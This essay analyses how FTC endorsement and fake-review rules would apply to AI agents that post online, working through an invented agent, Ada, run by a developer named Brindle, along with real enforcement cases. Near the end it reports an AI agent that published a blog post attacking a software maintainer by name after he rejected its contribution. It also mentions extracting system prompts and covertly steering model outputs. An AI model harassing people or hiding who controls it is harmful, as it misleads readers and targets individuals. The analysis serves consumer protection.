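If a case went to court, the FTC would have to prove that the connection was material. The nonprofit Truth in Advertising asked the FTC to make marketers show that their audience already understood a connection, but the agency answered that it could not shift the burden. The FTC does not always need a survey, because it can sometimes presume what consumers will believe. But in *Leonard Porter*, a 1976 case that the FTC (1983) cites in its deception statement, the Commission dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because its lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made the goods by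 hand.

### The same post in three places

If Ada's post appears on the website of Ada's developer, Brindle, beneath Brindle's logo, most readers would take it as a company praising itself. They are in much the same position as viewers of the film star's commercial, so the post probably needs no further sponsor disclosure.

However, a company may need to disclose the tie even on its own pages. In another FTC example, a professional tennis player under contract to a laser eye clinic praises the clinic in a personal social media post, and the clinic reposts it. The FTC thinks that the clinic's followers would still not expect the player to have been paid, because the post reads as a personal statement. The clinic should therefore disclose the relationship in its repost. A label on the player's original post is not enough if it doesn't show up clearly in the repost. Brindle would be in a similar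 position if it placed Ada's post among customer testimonials, because a visitor could easily take Ada for another company's agent that had chosen Brindle's tool.

A social media account in Ada's name has no company logo to show who runs it. According to FTC staff, the expectations of people who don't follow an account matter if they can see its posts. Brindle therefore could not defend an unlabelled post by showing that Ada's regular followers all knew who ran the account. Labels on earlier posts don't help newcomers, so each endorsement needs its own.

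The words "my maker's" partly disclose the tie. They resemble "my company's", which FTC staff recommend to employees who mention their employer's products. But Ada's post names neither the company nor the tool, and a reader could think the maker is a hobbyist. If Ada's next post says only "Brindle fixed this bug in four seconds", it will give readers no hint of the tie.

Many of an agent's public posts are replies. FTC staff give the example of someone paid by a trade association to promote its conference, who also answers questions about it on Twitter outside paid hours. That person's opinions about the conference still need a disclosure, because other people can see the replies. A link to the agenda probably doesn't, and neither does a private email to someone who already knows of the affiliation. By this reasoning, Ada could send a user the tool's manual without a label but would need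 one to recommend the tool. An influencer with a contract to endorse one brand should also disclose the contract when criticizing a competitor, so Ada's complaints about a rival's tool would need the same label as its praise for Brindle's.

A screenshot of a post usually shows the text but not the account's profile. If Brindle shares the screenshot, the clinic example applies almost exactly. If a stranger shares it, the stranger has no tie to disclose, and none of the Guides' examples holds a company responsible for how strangers crop its posts. The nearest guidance is in the FTC staff's guide to native advertising, which describes an advertiser's article with buttons that let readers post a link to it. The link looks like a link to any ordinary article, and staff want advertisers to make sure the format of such links does not mislead people. Applying this to every screenshot would be a stretch,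 but Brindle can avoid the problem by putting the disclosure in the text of the post.

### How many uninformed readers are enough?

The phrase "significant minority" comes from a footnote to the 1983 deception statement, where the FTC explains that an interpretation can be reasonable even if most consumers do not share it. The footnote cites *Heinz W. Kirchner* (1963), in which the Commission said that an advertisement is not deceptive merely because "an insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of its audience misunderstands it. For example, a baker may sell "Danish pastry" even if some people believe that all of it comes from Denmark. Neither the footnote nor the *Kirchner* passage gives a percentage.

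When several commenters asked for clearer guidance during the 2023 revision, the FTC declined to put a number on "significant" but pointed to its 2005 decision in *Telebrands*, which a federal appeals court upheld the next year. In that decision, the FTC said that a "net takeaway" of 10%, or even lower, was enough to find that advertisements communicated the claims at issue.

*In the Matter of Telebrands Corp., TV Savings, LLC, and Ajit Khubani* concerned the Ab Force, an abdominal belt with sales of more than $19 million. Leibowitz wrote for a unanimous Commission that false claims "can be communicated indirectly but with utter clarity". The Commission reached that view by analysing the advertisements itself. According to the FTC's announcement, a copy test, which surveys people who have just seen an advertisement, confirmed its reading.

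Net takeaway is the share of people who get a claim from the advertisement, minus the share who report the same claim after seeing a control version. The subtraction removes people who would have given that answer anyway, because they guessed or already believed it. The choice of control can be contentious. In a 2004 brief, FTC lawyers defended using a control advertisement that they considered flawed, and argued that a survey should not have to control for beliefs that a seller had clearly meant to exploit.

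The same method can test Ada's post. In an invented example, a researcher recruits 400 people who resemble Ada's readers and splits them at random into two groups of 200. One group sees the post with Brindle named only in the profile, and 54 people (27%) do not know who is behind it. The other group sees Brindle's name in the first line, and 16 people (8%) do not know. Naming Brindle in the first line therefore informs 19 more readers in every 100, or about 9,500 more if the post reaches 50,000 similar people.

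The 27% is the more direct figure for deciding whether Brindle has to do more than fill in a profile, because section 255.5 is about readers who don't understand the tie. The 19-point difference is more cautious, since some of the people who missed the name in the first line were probably not paying attention. Both are above the 10% in *Telebrands*. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Its standard error is the square root of (0.27 × 0.73 / 200) + (0.08 × 0.92 / 200), or about 3.7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 26 points.

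The comparison with *Telebrands* is only an analogy, because that case measured whether people took a particular claim from an advertisement, while this survey measures whether they know who is speaking. The FTC cites the 10% figure as an indication, not as a threshold for undisclosed ties.

The survey also doesn't test whether the tie is material. Some of the 54 uninformed readers might not care who runs Ada. The researcher could tell them and ask whether they now give the recommendation less weight. If almost none did, the FTC would have a much weaker case, however many people had missed the name.

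The survey also doesn't settle whether the label in the first line is good enough, because "or even lower" could mean that 8% is still too many. Showing a third group the post under a large banner naming Brindle could help settle this. If 7% of that group still did not know who was behind the post, the first-line label would be nearly as effective as a label can be, but if only 1% did not know, Brindle would have a reason to make its label more prominent.

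### Five ways to label Ada's post

A required disclosure must be "clear and conspicuous", which the FTC defines as difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. The disclosure must take the same form as the claim, visual or spoken, so a video in which Ada both talks and shows the tool on screen needs both kinds. Text should stand out by its size, contrast and position. Online, including on social media, the disclosure should be unavoidable, and nothing else in the message may contradict it.

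The FTC requires online disclosures to be unavoidable because it says they are not effective otherwise. It kept this requirement after an advertising trade group objected that it was unlikely to benefit consumers. The FTC also considers a label inadequate if it works on a computer but is hard to see on a phone, because some of the audience will use phones.

**The brand in the agent's name.** Brindle could rename the account "Brindle Ada". The name appears above every post and is usually visible in screenshots. The native advertising guide provides some support for this approach. FTC staff think that when a paint company's video appears in a social media feed under the company's own name, users will attribute it to the company. They still want a label inside the video, because it looks like the work of an independent home improvement show.

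"Brindle Ada" is less clear than a company name alone. The name could refer to an agent that Brindle runs or to someone else's agent that uses Brindle's software. FTC staff also warn employees that naming their employer may not be an adequate disclosure if readers don't connect the company with the product. If Brindle sells its coding tool under another brand, many readers wouldn't learn of the tie from the account name.

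**A line in the profile**, such as "AI agent run by Brindle", is accurate and easy to understand, but it is inadequate because readers can easily miss it. The Guides reject a very similar disclosure, in which an influencer mentions payment from a vitamin manufacturer only on profile pages. FTC staff also tell employees that a profile disclosure isn't enough, adding that even people who read the profile may not associate the employer with the product.

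Brindle could add the footer "Ada is an AI agent run by Brindle" to every essay or post. FTC staff expect many readers to stop before the end of a page, and they consider a disclosure more effective when it is close to the endorsement or part of it. In a two-line post, the footer may be visible without a click. In a long post, the platform may show only the opening lines until the reader clicks "more". The disclosure is inadequate if readers can see the praise without that click but not the disclosure.

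FTC staff see no difference between "#ad" and "Ad:" at the start of a post, and think either would probably work. A hashtag at the end of a long post, or in a cluster of others, is easier to miss. Staff also doubt that people would notice the "ad" in "#coolstyllead", where it follows an imaginary company's name. The capitals in "#BrindleAd" make it somewhat easier to read, but people could still miss the "Ad". Plain "#ad" doesn't identify the advertiser, and staff say an endorser should probably name the sponsor when its identity is unclear and would matter to consumers.

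**An opening sentence** is the safest of the five. The post could begin, "I'm an AI agent run by Brindle, which sells this tool." This names the company and explains the relationship in ordinary words, and readers see it before the praise. It also stays in a screenshot unless someone deliberately crops it out.

A disclosure must give the nature of the connection, though not every detail. In one FTC example, a reviewer discloses receiving a 99-cent app for free but not a $50 payment. The disclosure is inadequate because readers would assume there was nothing else. "Brindle gave me free access to its tool" would mislead in much the same way if Brindle also built Ada and runs its account. "Sponsored by Brindle" is better but still suggests an independent speaker who accepted a sponsor. FTC staff say that the word "paid" is not enough for an employee or a co-owner, and Ada's dependence on Brindle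 is at least as close as an employee's.

Brindle does not need to attach the disclosure to everything Ada writes. The tennis player in the FTC's example also wears a sponsor's clothes during a television interview but doesn't mention them, and no disclosure is necessary. A post in which Ada explains a sorting algorithm and promotes nothing would not need one either. Labelling it "#ad" could confuse people, as FTC staff note about an influencer's non-promotional posts from a sponsored trip.

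### Knowing the speaker is a machine and knowing who runs it

The same five labels give different results when the question is whether readers can tell that Ada is software.

| Label | Example | Can readers tell that Ada is software? | Can they tell who is behind the post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand in the name | "Brindle Ada" | Not reliably | Often, if they know that Brindle sells the tool |
| Profile line | "AI agent run by Brindle" | Only if they open the profile | Only if they open the profile |
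| Footer | "Ada is an AI agent run by Brindle" | Only if they read to the end | Only if they read to the end |
| Hashtag | "#ad" | No | No, only that the post is an advertisement |
| Opening sentence | "I'm an AI agent run by Brindle, which sells this tool." | Yes | Yes |

Section 255.5 deals with the last column. It covers connections between an endorser and a seller, and being software isn't one. A post that began "I work for Brindle" would disclose the commercial tie, but readers could still picture a human employee. Beginning with "I'm an AI agent" instead would correct that picture without telling them who had deployed the agent.

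Disclosing that Ada is an AI can make readers more likely to miss its commercial tie. If Ada wrote, "I'm an AI, so nobody pays me to say this", every word could be true. But a reader might conclude that Ada had no commercial interest in the tool, even though Ada's developer sells it. The FTC considers a message's overall impression, so the truth of the individual words would not protect Brindle.

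The duty to reveal that Ada is software has a different basis in the Guides. Under section 255.1(g), an endorsement is deceptive if it uses the image of someone other than the endorser and misrepresents a material attribute of the endorser. The FTC's example is genuine testimonials for an acne treatment shown beside stock photographs of people with nearly perfect skin. If Brindle put a photograph of a human programmer on Ada's account, the FTC could ask whether being human was a material attribute. Being human would probably be material to a claim that a tool is comfortable to use through a long working day, but readers might not care about it when the claim is how many bugs the tool fixed in a recorded test. The Guides do not settle this question for machines.

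### When the message is the company's own

Brindle might still persuade the FTC that Ada is only a spokesperson and that its posts are not endorsements. Section 255.5 would then not apply, but concealing the source could still be deceptive. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016) covers advertising that misleads people about its nature or source, even if all its claims about the product are true.

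The FTC applied this principle to newspapers long before social media. In 1968 it considered a column that described local restaurants, with details of their chefs, cooking and prices. The column looked like an independent feature but was advertising, and the FTC suggested printing "ADVERTISEMENT" close to it in clear, readily noticeable type. The FTC had also warned that an advertisement may copy a news article so exactly that even this caption would not keep it from deceiving readers.

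In a later case, a bookseller mailed out what looked like a review torn from a magazine, with a ragged left edge and part of an unrelated article on the back. A sticky note addressed the recipient by first name and read, "Try this. It works! J." The FTC's complaint was about the way the mailing was disguised. A language model can produce a convincing review and a personal note for every recipient far more cheaply than a printer could.

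The 2015 statement also treats a misleading format as material if it is likely to affect what people do about the product or the advertisement itself, such as whether they choose to read it. This could help the FTC act against a machine persona whose posts do not lead directly to a purchase. The disguise affects a person's choice if they would have ignored a company's advertisement but stop to read or answer a post that seems to come from an independent programmer.

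Some advertisements are obvious without a label. The FTC's example is a picture of a sports car with the headline "Come and Drive [X] today", which readers would recognise as an ad even in a stream of news stories. A post from Brindle's account saying "Try Brindle's coding tool free for 30 days" is just as obvious.

An article is harder to recognise as advertising. Suppose Brindle pays a programming news site to run a piece by Ada entitled "Seven Mistakes New Programmers Make". The piece gives no personal opinion, so it may not be an endorsement, but it lists the features of Brindle's tool that prevent each mistake. The native advertising guide includes a similar example, in which a running-shoe company's article on training mistakes recommends the company's shoes. FTC staff want a label beside the headline on the magazine's main page and another on the article itself, because some readers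 will arrive by a direct link. A label that readers see only after clicking comes too late, because they have already been misled into clicking. Brindle would need to identify the piece as its advertisement in both places, and a byline reading "Ada, AI agent" would not do that.

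## What has enforcement punished, and who answers for an agent that posts by itself?

The FTC's best-known endorsement cases involve people, including employees, radio hosts and fashion influencers. But those cases are the best guide to how the agency would treat an agent like Ada, because Ada's posts could also hide an employer, a fee, or a lack of any experience with the product. The companies settled all six cases described here. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law, and a company that settles does not admit that it did. The facts are therefore mostly allegations that no court has tested.

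### Staff who posed as customers

Reverb Communications was a public relations agency that worked for video game developers. The FTC alleged that between November 2008 and May 2009, the agency and its owner, Tracie Snitker, reviewed clients' games in Apple's iTunes store from accounts that looked like those of ordinary players. One review read "One of the best apps just got better". The reviews did not disclose that the developers had hired Reverb, or that it often received a percentage of the sales. The 2010 case was the FTC's first enforcement action related to its newly revised Endorsement Guides. The final order required Reverb and Snitker to take down the misleading reviews and to disclose such ties in future.

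Reverb argued that its employees had acted on their own. In a statement quoted in iMediaEthics' *PR Firm removes iTunes reviews FTC says are misleading the public*, the agency said that seven of its 16 employees had bought games it was working on, and that their posts were "neither mandated by Reverb nor connected to our policies". A developer could offer a similar excuse for an agent's post that no one on its staff requested. Reverb called the matter frivolous and settled, so no court ruled on the argument.

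In the next case, management did ask for the posts. Deutsch LA was Sony's advertising agency for the launch of the PlayStation Vita, a handheld game console. According to the FTC, about a month before the launch an assistant account executive emailed the whole agency asking staff to post about the console on Twitter with the campaign's hashtag, "#gamechanger". Several employees posted praise from their personal accounts without mentioning Deutsch or Sony. The FTC objected that the agency had encouraged the posts without instructing employees to disclose the connection. It did not accuse the agency of telling anyone to hide it.

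An operator could easily repeat that omission with an AI agent. If Brindle's system prompt tells Ada to build excitement about the coding tool and doesn't mention disclosure, it resembles the Deutsch email. It may also be better evidence than most office conversations, because it is written down.

Sunday Riley Modern Skincare went further. The FTC alleged that between November 2015 and August 2017 the company's managers, including its chief executive, Sunday Riley, used fake accounts to review their own products on Sephora's website. After Sephora removed some of the reviews, the company obtained a virtual private network to hide the source of its reviews. Riley emailed staff instructions to create three accounts each under different identities, always leave five stars, and "dislike" negative reviews until they disappeared, adding that this "directly translates into sales!!"

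The 2019 settlement required the company and Riley to disclose connections with reviewers and to teach employees to do the same. It did not require them to pay anything (Dwyer, 2019, *This Skincare Company Admitted to Posting Fraudulent Reviews but Escaped FTC Punishment*). Two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, voted against the settlement. Chopra objected that it let the company keep whatever it had gained from the reviews.

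Riley needed employees to cooperate, and someone kept the email. An operator could give one AI agent 50 customer personas and have it write all their reviews in an afternoon, without involving employees who might object or complain to the FTC.

### A script full of someone else's experience

In 2019 Google hired iHeartMedia and 11 other radio networks to have presenters promote its Pixel 4 phone. Google's first-person scripts included the line "It's my favorite phone camera out there, especially in low light". The FTC alleged that the presenters had not received the phone before recording and airing most of the ads, so they neither owned nor regularly used it. Stations broadcast nearly 29,000 of these endorsements in 2019 and 2020. Google paid iHeartMedia more than $2.6 million, according to Inside Privacy's *Google and iHeartMedia Reach Settlements with FTC and States for Deceptive Endorsements*.

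The presenters in the Pixel 4 advertisements described photographs they had never taken, and the FTC's complaint did not depend on whether the phone had a good camera. Ada's claim to have tried every coding tool would have the same problem if untrue, even if nobody had scripted it. The FTC and seven states pursued the two companies that produced the advertisements, and the resulting orders bar both companies from misrepresenting whether endorsers have used a product.

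### Paid posts without a label

In March 2015 the retailer Lord & Taylor gave 50 fashion influencers the same paisley dress and paid each between $1,000 and $4,000 to post a picture of themselves wearing it. The contracts required them to tag the company and use the hashtag "#DesignLab", and the company approved every post in advance. Lord & Taylor did not require them to disclose the payment, and none of them did. The FTC calculated that the posts reached 11.4 million Instagram users in two days. The dress sold out. Lord & Taylor also paid for and edited an article in the online magazine *Nylon* that gave readers no sign it was advertising.

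Lord & Taylor could not plausibly claim that it had no control over the wording, since it had specified a hashtag and read every caption. An operator that writes an agent's instructions has at least as much opportunity to add a disclosure. The 2016 settlement required the company to set up a program to monitor and review its endorsement campaigns.

Teami, a company that sold teas and skincare products, had disclosures in its influencers' posts, but Instagram users could not see them without clicking "more". According to the FTC, its staff had warned Teami about this problem in April 2018, and the practice continued. The agency sued in 2020 over the hidden disclosures and claims that the teas could cause weight loss and fight cancer. It sent warning letters to ten influencers, including the rapper Cardi B, but did not sue them. The court order required Teami to monitor its endorsers and, as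 Truth in Advertising reported, to drop and stop paying anyone who intentionally failed to disclose the relationship.

### What the cases cost

| Case | Who came under the order | Money paid |
|---|---|---|
| Reverb (2010) | The agency and its owner | None announced |
| Deutsch LA (2014) | The agency | None announced; Sony separately offered refunds over claims about the console |
| Lord & Taylor (2016) | The retailer | None announced |
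| Sunday Riley (2019) | The company and its chief executive | None |
| Teami (2020) | The company and its two owners | $1 million of a $15.2 million judgment, because the defendants could not pay the rest |
| Google and iHeartMedia (2022) | Both companies | $9.4 million in penalties under state judgments |

Companies paid very little of this money for hiding a connection. Sony offered buyers $25 in cash or credit, or a $50 voucher, because it had exaggerated what the console could do. TheWrap's *Sony Will Refund Consumers Over Misleading PlayStation Vita Ads After FTC Action* put the possible total above $750,000. The FTC returned more than $930,000 to Teami customers, whom it described as buyers of teas sold with deceptive health claims. The $9.4 million in the Pixel case was for made-up accounts of using the phone, and it went to the states.

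An FTC order mainly makes a second offense more expensive. When the agency announced the Pixel settlement in 2022, each violation of a final order could bring a civil penalty of up to $46,517. A first offender under Section 5 usually faces no such penalty. In 2021, the Supreme Court also ruled that the FTC could not use Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, on which it had relied, to recover money in federal court. The FTC has urged Congress to restore that power. For now, a company that hides its connection to an AI agent for the first time risks an embarrassing press release and years of compliance reports, but not necessarily a fine.

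### The 2024 rule on fake reviews

The FTC's partial answer was a trade regulation rule, 16 CFR Part 465, which took effect on October 21, 2024. It allows the agency to seek civil penalties for a first offense if the violation was knowing. The rule covers consumer reviews, which appear on review sites and shop pages, and testimonials, which are advertising messages that appear to give the experience of a customer or celebrity. A business may not write, create or sell a review or testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience with it was.

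The first draft of the FTC's reviews rule prohibited reviews by anyone who "does not exist". Two trade associations objected that this would ban satire and other harmless speech. In its notice of the final rule, *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), the FTC agreed that the draft could have banned virtual influencers, which it had not intended. The final rule therefore prohibits only material misrepresentations. If Brindle invents a freelance programmer named Tom who says the coding tool saved his business, it misrepresents that Tom exists. An agent that introduces itself as an AI does not make that misrepresentation. FTC staff confirm in published answers that the rule does not generally ban AI avatars in marketing.

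Ada's own post probably falls outside the rule. The definition of a consumer testimonial refers to the experiences of "a consumer", and the rule calls the person who gives one an "individual". An openly artificial speaker is not obviously a consumer or an individual, and FTC staff say that these provisions don't cover endorsements by businesses and other entities. The rule also requires fewer kinds of statements to be true than the Guides do. According to staff, it covers what happened when a reviewer used a product but not the reviewer's opinion of it. The claim "I have tried every coding tool" could therefore violate the rule, but the opinion "my maker's is the best" could not.

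The rule's only disclosure requirements concern insiders. Officers and managers may not write reviews or testimonials of their own business without a clear and conspicuous disclosure, and a business may not spread undisclosed testimonials from its officers, managers, employees or agents if it knew or should have known of the relationship. Staff explain that "agents" means people such as representatives of advertising and public relations firms, and doesn't include paid influencers. The word is even less likely to cover an AI agent such as Ada. If Brindle's chief executive used Ada to draft a glowing customer review and posted it under a made-up name, the rule would apply to the executive whether or not Ada counted as an agent.

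A third ban fits AI systems better. A business may not misrepresent that a website, organization or entity it controls provides independent reviews or opinions about a category of products that includes its own. Staff read this as covering a company that invents a seal of approval and awards it to itself. It would probably also cover the secretly owned AI reviewer that ranks coding tools. Staff say that if such a site expressly claims to be independent, disclosing the owner does not correct the false claim. If the site only implies independence, they say a disclosure may or may not be enough.

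The rule also bars businesses from buying or procuring fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers or likes generated by bots, if they know or should know the indicators are fake and use them to misrepresent their influence for a commercial purpose. The FTC gives "procure" its ordinary meaning, "to obtain." If Brindle directed 500 other agents to follow Ada and like every post, it might be procuring fake indicators even without paying anyone, though no published case has tested this.

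The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, a figure KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) still listed in August 2026. Neither the rule nor the FTC specifies exactly how to count violations, and the agency leaves that to the courts. If a court counted each review as a violation, 30 fake reviews could cost up to about $1.6 million, and 10,000 machine-written ones up to about $531 million. A court is unlikely to impose the second figure, since it must weigh factors set out in the FTC Act and may choose a much lower amount. Still, counting each review could worry a company whose software writes them by the thousand. Customers and competitors cannot sue under the rule, so it depends on government enforcement.

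The FTC first used the Consumer Reviews Rule in public on December 22, 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gives examples of the conduct, such as paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, and obtaining reviews from people who had never used the product. The letters were not formal findings, but they gave the companies five business days to identify a responsible person and describe what they would do. KJK notes that the letters arose from consumer complaints and from information the companies had submitted. An agent that posts under convincing customer names may generate few complaints, because the people it misleads don't know that anything is wrong.

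Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that on May 11, 2026, the Department of Justice, acting on a notification from the FTC, joined Illinois's attorney general in suing a company called Premium Home Service, along with its owner. They alleged violations of Section 5, the reviews rule and a financial privacy law, and asked for civil penalties. Minnesota's attorney general sued separately over substantially similar claims, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. The company allegedly misrepresented, among other things, whether its reviews were truthful.

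### The Rytr order and its reversal

It is harder to decide how to treat a company that sells software that writes fake reviews than a company that posts them. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could, among many other functions, generate testimonials and reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that a user could type in a few words and receive a detailed review containing specifics the user had never supplied. Those specifics would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted the review. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews.

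The FTC accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive, and of an unfair practice. The consent order, which became final in December 2024, barred the company from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials but did not require a payment. Three commissioners supported the case and two, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, opposed it.

The majority argued that a review is useful to readers only because it reports someone's experience, and that this function made up the experience. The FTC had some precedent for pursuing a supplier. In the same 2019 announcement as the Sunday Riley case, it charged Devumi, which had filled more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers, with giving its customers the means to deceive others.

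The dissenters thought Rytr was different because a fake follower has practically no honest use, while a real customer who struggles to write can ask for a draft, correct the details and post an honest review. The complaint described reviews that users had generated but did not show that they had published false ones. In the dissenters' view, treating a tool as illegal because some customers might misuse it would expose many honest developers to liability. In December 2025, with Ferguson now chairman, the FTC reopened the case and set the order aside, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It concluded that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

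The dissenters were right that there was little evidence of actual deception. Their comparison of Rytr to an ordinary drafting aid is less convincing, because such a tool would not add that a rash cleared up in three days when the user had mentioned only a face cream. A narrower order requiring Rytr to stop inventing such details might have addressed both concerns.

Fake reviews remain illegal after the reversal. The FTC sent its ten warning letters in the same month, which suggests that it now prefers to pursue the business that uses a false review over the one that supplied the software. This does not protect Brindle, because Brindle publishes what Ada writes. It may help a company that only supplies the model another business uses to run a deceptive persona, since that company is in roughly Rytr's position.

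### Who answers when no person wrote the post

The Guides divide responsibility among advertisers, endorsers and intermediaries. Advertisers may be liable for misleading or unsubstantiated statements made through endorsements, and for failing to disclose unexpected material connections (section 255.1(d)). Endorsers may be liable, for example, when they say something they know or should know is deceptive, or falsely say they have used a product (section 255.1(e)). Advertising agencies, public relations firms, review brokers and similar intermediaries may be liable when they help create or spread endorsements they know or should know are deceptive, or when they hire and direct endorsers who fail to make necessary disclosures (section 255.1(f)).

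If Ada is the endorser, nobody can enforce section 255.1(e) against it, because Ada has no money, cannot sign a consent order, and is not one of the persons, partnerships or corporations that Section 5 covers. But under section 255.1(d), the company behind a deceptive endorsement can be liable even if the endorser is not. The FTC gives the example of a dermatologist who recommends an acne treatment after reading a study that appeared sound, when the manufacturer had withheld a larger and better study that found no benefit. The manufacturer is liable for the claim, but the dermatologist, who had no reason to suspect anything, is not. If Brindle gives Ada only the benchmark tests that Brindle's tool won, Brindle is in the manufacturer's position, regardless of what one thinks Ada can know.

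In another example, a skincare company asks an influencer to review a body lotion, and the influencer claims that it cures eczema. The company never said so or supplied any material that did, but it is still liable if it lacks evidence for the claim. A developer whose agent invents a feature or a test result would have trouble distinguishing its case from this one, since the lotion company could also say that its endorser made up the claim.

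Under Section 255.1(d), advertisers should give endorsers guidance, monitor their compliance and act when they don't comply. The FTC rejected a commenter's objection that monitoring endorsers was unreasonable and unnecessary. Taking these steps in good faith is not a safe harbor, but it should make deceptive claims rarer and enforcement less likely. For employees' posts, the FTC expects an employer to monitor only if it asked for the posts or has other reason to know about them. Brindle could not rely on that limit because it set up Ada to post in public.

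Software is in some ways easier to monitor than people. An operator can keep a record of everything an agent writes and can hold posts for approval, as Anthropic does with Claude's Corner. But an agent may post too much for an employee to review. Suppose that Ada writes 2,000 replies a day and leaves out a necessary disclosure in 0.5% of them, or ten a day. An employee who reads a random 100 replies has about a 39% chance of seeing any of the ten (1 − 0.995^100). Reading 600 would raise the chance to about 95% but take most of a working day. A program that checks every reply for Brindle's name before publication would catch more of these omissions with little effort, and the employee could then concentrate on false claims, which are harder to detect automatically.

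Part 465's ban on writing or creating fake testimonials does not mention knowledge, but the FTC can obtain civil penalties only for knowing violations. A false testimonial that Ada composed overnight might therefore violate the rule before anyone at Brindle had read it. Whether Brindle "knew" would presumably depend on its staff, its records and any earlier warnings. The rule has a looser standard for testimonials that a business merely spreads. There, "should have known" is enough, and FTC staff say that a business should look into red flags. An operator that never reads its own logs would have a weak defense if it said it had seen no red flags.

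Responsibility is less clear when several companies are involved. If Brindle hires a marketing agency to set up the agent, and the agent runs on a third company's model, Brindle is the advertiser and the agency is an intermediary. The model's supplier resembles the firms that the FTC said it would not treat as intermediaries because they "merely provide such production services". The commenter who raised the point had described firms that take no part in developing an advertisement's content, but here the language model writes all of it. Still, the supplier does not choose the product, see the campaign or publish the post. The FTC would have a much better case against a supplier that offered a ready-made "satisfied customer" persona.

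Finally, a stranger may run the agent. If a hobbyist's agent praises Brindle's tool and Brindle has no connection with the agent, Brindle becomes liable only if it republishes the praise. Whether a developer sponsors unsolicited praise from its own model is a separate question, which the FTC's 2026 proposal on steered AI outputs also concerns.

### An agent with no visible owner

All of this assumes somebody can find the operator. In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted a human contributor behind such changes. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice against AI.

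Shambaugh could read the post and see the agent's account, but neither showed who was running it. The agent used OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so no single company had a list of owners. Someone claiming to be the operator later contacted him anonymously and said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it was posted. This is a stronger version of Reverb's defense, because Reverb's employees knew what they were posting.

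The attack promoted no product, so it was probably outside Section 5. Promotional agents are easier to trace, because somebody has to receive the customer's money and an investigator can work backward from the product. Whoever sells a $399 website audit, like the one offered in a message to 404 Media, eventually needs a way to take payment.

But knowing who benefits from an agent's posts may not reveal who operates it. An anonymous agent that praises Brindle could belong to Brindle, to a marketer who earns commission on sales, to an enthusiastic customer, or to a rival who wants to embarrass the company. Brindle would have to answer for its own agent and probably for the marketer's, but not for the customer's or the rival's. The social network and the company that hosts the agent's website may have account or payment records that identify the operator. Readers can't see those records, which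 is a good reason for the disclosure to name the operator and not just the product.

In 2026, a Munich court ruled that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results, are Google's own words. A search company can normally argue that the people who wrote the pages it links to should answer for them. But Google's software writes the summaries and Google publishes them on its own results page, so there is no other author to sue. The ruling applies German law and does not bind the FTC or American courts, but its reasoning suits an agent like Ada, whose developer both supplies the software and publishes the result.

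If Ada's words are Brindle's, Brindle must be able to support every factual claim in them, as it must for claims on its website. They would also look more like the statements of a company spokesperson, which the FTC does not treat as endorsements. But the court decided whose words the summaries were, while the American definition of an endorsement depends on whose views readers think they are getting. A post could therefore count as Brindle's words even if most of its readers took it for the opinion of an independent programmer.

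## Is it sponsorship if nobody asked the model to praise its maker?

In most of the enforcement cases, somebody had asked for the praise in an email, a script or a contract. An AI agent can praise its developer without being asked. The praise may result from the model's training, or from staff choosing which of its texts to publish. Investigators would then have no request to find, even though readers would see the same post.

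### Four routes to the same post

Suppose Brindle runs Ada's account and also trains the language model behind it. Ada posts, "Brindle's tool is the best one for this job." An employee may have instructed Ada to recommend the tool, but that instruction would stay in Brindle's records unless a leak, a lawsuit or an FTC demand revealed it.

Brindle could instead use the system prompt to tell Ada to mention the tool whenever it is relevant. Outsiders can sometimes recover a system prompt by asking the model to repeat it, but they can't be sure the recovered text is complete. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) recovered the system prompt of OpenAI's GPT-4o this way in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*.

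Training doesn't leave behind a written instruction that someone could later find. Developers adjust a model's internal numbers using example texts and ratings of its answers. If the examples include a lot of warm writing about Brindle, or the raters like answers that recommend Brindle's tool, the finished model may recommend it more often, even if nobody intended that. An outsider can detect the tendency only by collecting many answers and comparing them.

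Staff choose what to publish after the model has finished writing. If Ada drafts 20 essays, four of which praise Brindle, and an employee publishes those four and two others, two thirds of the published essays praise the company, compared with a fifth of the drafts. Readers can't tell that the share was lower among the drafts, because they never see the other 14. Anthropic has this kind of choice over Claude's Corner.

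| Route | What an outsider can observe | Fit with a rule built around payment |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | The post, and the instruction only if it leaks or investigators obtain it | Good; a seller requested the message |
| System prompt | The post, and sometimes the prompt | Good if the prompt asks for promotion, poor if it only states who made the agent |
| Training | A tendency across many answers | Poor; there may be no request and no payment |
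| Selection by staff | Only the texts that staff published | Fair; nobody requested praise, but the company chose to publish it |

Even a careful test of Ada's answers may not reveal which route produced a tendency. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves this for training and one kind of steering while a model is running. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and other software can change those probabilities before the system picks a word.

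Suppose that, at some point in an answer, Ada's model gives Brindle's tool a 20% chance of being named and a rival's tool 80%, and Brindle wants 60% and 40%. Software could multiply the first probability by 3 and the second by 0.5, or Brindle could train a different model that gives 60% and 40% without adjustment. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell which method was used.

The proof assumes that the outsider has only the answers. Camargo notes that timing measurements, controlled comparisons or access to the company's systems could reveal more. But a typical reader has much less than the outsider in the proof, often a single post.

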